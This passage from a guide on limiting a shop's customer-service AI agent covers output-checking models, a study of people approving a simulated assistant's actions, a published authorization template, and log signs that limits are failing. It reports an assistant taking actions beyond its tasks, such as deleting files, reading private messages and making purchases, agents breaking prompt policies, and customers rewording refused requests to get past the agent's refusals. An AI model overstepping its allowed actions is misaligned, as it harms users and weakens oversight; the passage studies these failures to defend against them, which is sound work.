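### Model-based checks and human approval

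Checking the shop's replies requires interpreting language, so a second model reads each one before it goes out. It looks for advice on excluded subjects, promises of compensation, and delivery dates that don't appear in the order record. The dates are fairly easy to check against the record. The other two depend on a classifier, and because few replies will break the rules, many of its alarms will be false. The shop can tolerate false alarms if they only make the agent rewrite its reply, but not if they end the conversation.

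Human approval seems the natural choice for everything else, but it may protect less than a drafter expects. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant took the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven of them were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them:

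| Part of the day | Needed for the assigned tasks | Beyond the assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Search the inbox for trip confirmations; move a promotional e-mail to the bin; add the trip to the calendar; correct the time of an event; reply to a dinner invitation | Call the airport to confirm the flight |
| Afternoon | Look up the travel time to the airport; book a 35-dollar ride; message a roommate | Add 12-dollar travel insurance; permanently delete an old timesheet; read recent bank transactions |
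| Evening | Draft an itinerary; invite a colleague to a meeting; delete a duplicate itinerary | Post publicly about the trip; buy a 25-dollar lounge pass; read private messages |

One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model approved eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

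| | Approved every action | A model referred doubtful actions | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the tasks that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about such actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

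The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually agreed when the assistant asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Every action that read private information went beyond the tasks, so "never" would not have blocked any needed work, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category and only ten chose "never". People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

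Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why the rule-writers approved more. The rule-writers also saw only the actions that their own rules had referred to them. Their difference from the group with the model was not reliable after a strict statistical correction. Late recruits all joined the rule-writing group, though the results were similar without them. Nothing real was at stake, and people may guard an actual bank account more carefully than an imaginary one.

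Even so, a drafter should expect the same temptation. "Ask" is less cautious than it looks, because it leaves the decision to somebody who may be busy and looking at a plausible request. The shop's bound therefore settles most cases in advance and sends only the exceptions, such as gift-card refunds, to employees who can see the order record. To check that these employees still read requests carefully, the shop can add a few that they should refuse to the queue each week and count how many they approve.

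### How published templates fill in the task field

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), which the consultancy Capgemini helped write, contains a template called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation completes one for each deployment. The template has seven sections: identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs.

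The task field is in the first section, where the organisation writes the agent's mission, the tasks in scope and the tasks out of scope. The third section sorts individual actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also has a register of "consequential events", which lists why each one matters, whether it can be reversed, who approves it and where to escalate it if something goes wrong. For the shop, looking up an order would be permitted, changing an address conditional and issuing a voucher prohibited. The register entry for an address change would record that the shop can reverse it until dispatch, and that the customer has to enter a code before the change is made.

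The template's task field is complete once the right people have approved it, whereas each limit on actions needs a technical enforcement point, and the organisation must not rely on AI-based oversight alone for critical limits. This is sensible, since limits on actions are much easier to enforce than limits on tasks, but an organisation could write "customer service" in the task field, get it approved and satisfy the template. The organisation also chooses its own task names and level of detail, so the shop would have to bring its own method for both.

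The template handles changes best. Any change to scope, tools or authority needs new evidence and new signatures, and the profile keeps a dated record of each version. The World Economic Forum based the template on working groups, workshops and interviews, so it reflects what practitioners consider good practice. Nobody has measured whether companies that use it have fewer incidents. A small company would find three phases of approvals burdensome, and might keep only the task field, the table of actions and the change log.

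AWS instead advises giving each agent one function, which makes the task field as short as possible. The shop's agent would become three, and only one of them would have the refund tool. This helps the shop because a customer who manipulates the agent that answers questions can't get any money from it.

The advice is weaker on enforcement. AWS describes a single, well-defined system prompt as "the easiest constraint to enforce", but the agents that Hong and colleagues tested had the full policy in their prompts and still broke its enforceable rules in at least 20% of runs. The shop's protection would come from the dedicated tool permissions that AWS pairs with the prompt. Rejecting out-of-scope requests before they reach the model works for a form with fixed fields, but a customer's free text needs another model to interpret it. One of the two measures AWS suggests tracking is whether the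 output has the right format, but a refund to the wrong person can be correctly formatted. Amazon sells the services it recommends, but the separation of tools is worth copying with any supplier's software.

### Signs in the logs that the bound is failing

A bound that was right on the first day can stop working even if no one changes its wording. To notice this, the shop has to record, for every session, the customer's request, the tool calls and their arguments, each refusal and its reason, any approval, and the versions of the model and the bound.

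Customers will learn to present excluded requests as allowed ones. Someone with an 80-dollar order may ask the shop to split it in two, or describe a tax question as a question about a receipt. The logs will show a refusal, then a reworded request from the same account, and sometimes a success. Refunds may also begin to cluster just below 50 dollars. An employee who reads those sessions can tell an honest customer who explained herself badly from one who has found a gap. If several customers use the same wording, somebody has probably published it.

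A new tool can widen a class without changing the class's name. If the marketing team adds a tool for issuing vouchers, the agent is still doing customer service, but it can now give away money that the refund limit doesn't count. The log shows calls to a tool that isn't in the bound, and software can refuse them until someone has reviewed the tool. Changes to an existing tool are harder to detect, for example if the refund tool gains an option to pay a different card. The shop can catch them by comparing each tool's description with a saved copy every day.

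Yan's tests suggest that a person, rather than a model, should sort new tools into permitted and forbidden kinds. With a simulated "never" rule for each kind of action, a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered. It also gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels on different runs.

The mix of requests can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent mishandles 0.5% of refund requests in English and 3% in Portuguese. If 10% of requests are in Portuguese, the overall failure rate is 0.75%, which is within the shop's limit. If the shop starts advertising in Brazil and that share rises to 30%, the failure rate becomes 1.25%. No single session looks unusual, so the shop has to compare each month's proportions of languages, products and kinds of request with those in its test sessions. If the agent hands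 over a growing share of sessions to employees, customers may now want something the bound leaves out.

The old test sessions don't cover an updated model, so the shop has to notice every update. A planned update appears in the log as a new version number. A supplier may also change a model without changing its name, and the first sign may then be a jump in the number of tool calls per session or in the share that the code refuses. If refused refunds rise from 2% of attempts to 6%, the shop has lost no money, but the agent's unchecked replies may have changed too, so the shop should repeat its tests. Between updates, an employee who reads ten random sessions a day covers about 300 a month, which is enough to check the 1% limit for the agent as a whole but not for each of its jobs.

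If a log shows no refusals, the agent may be behaving well or a check may have stopped running. The shop can find out which by sending its own forbidden requests every day, such as an address change with the wrong code or a refund on somebody else's order, and raising an alarm if one succeeds. A daily request for a password link to an unregistered e-mail address would probably have exposed Meta's fault in April.
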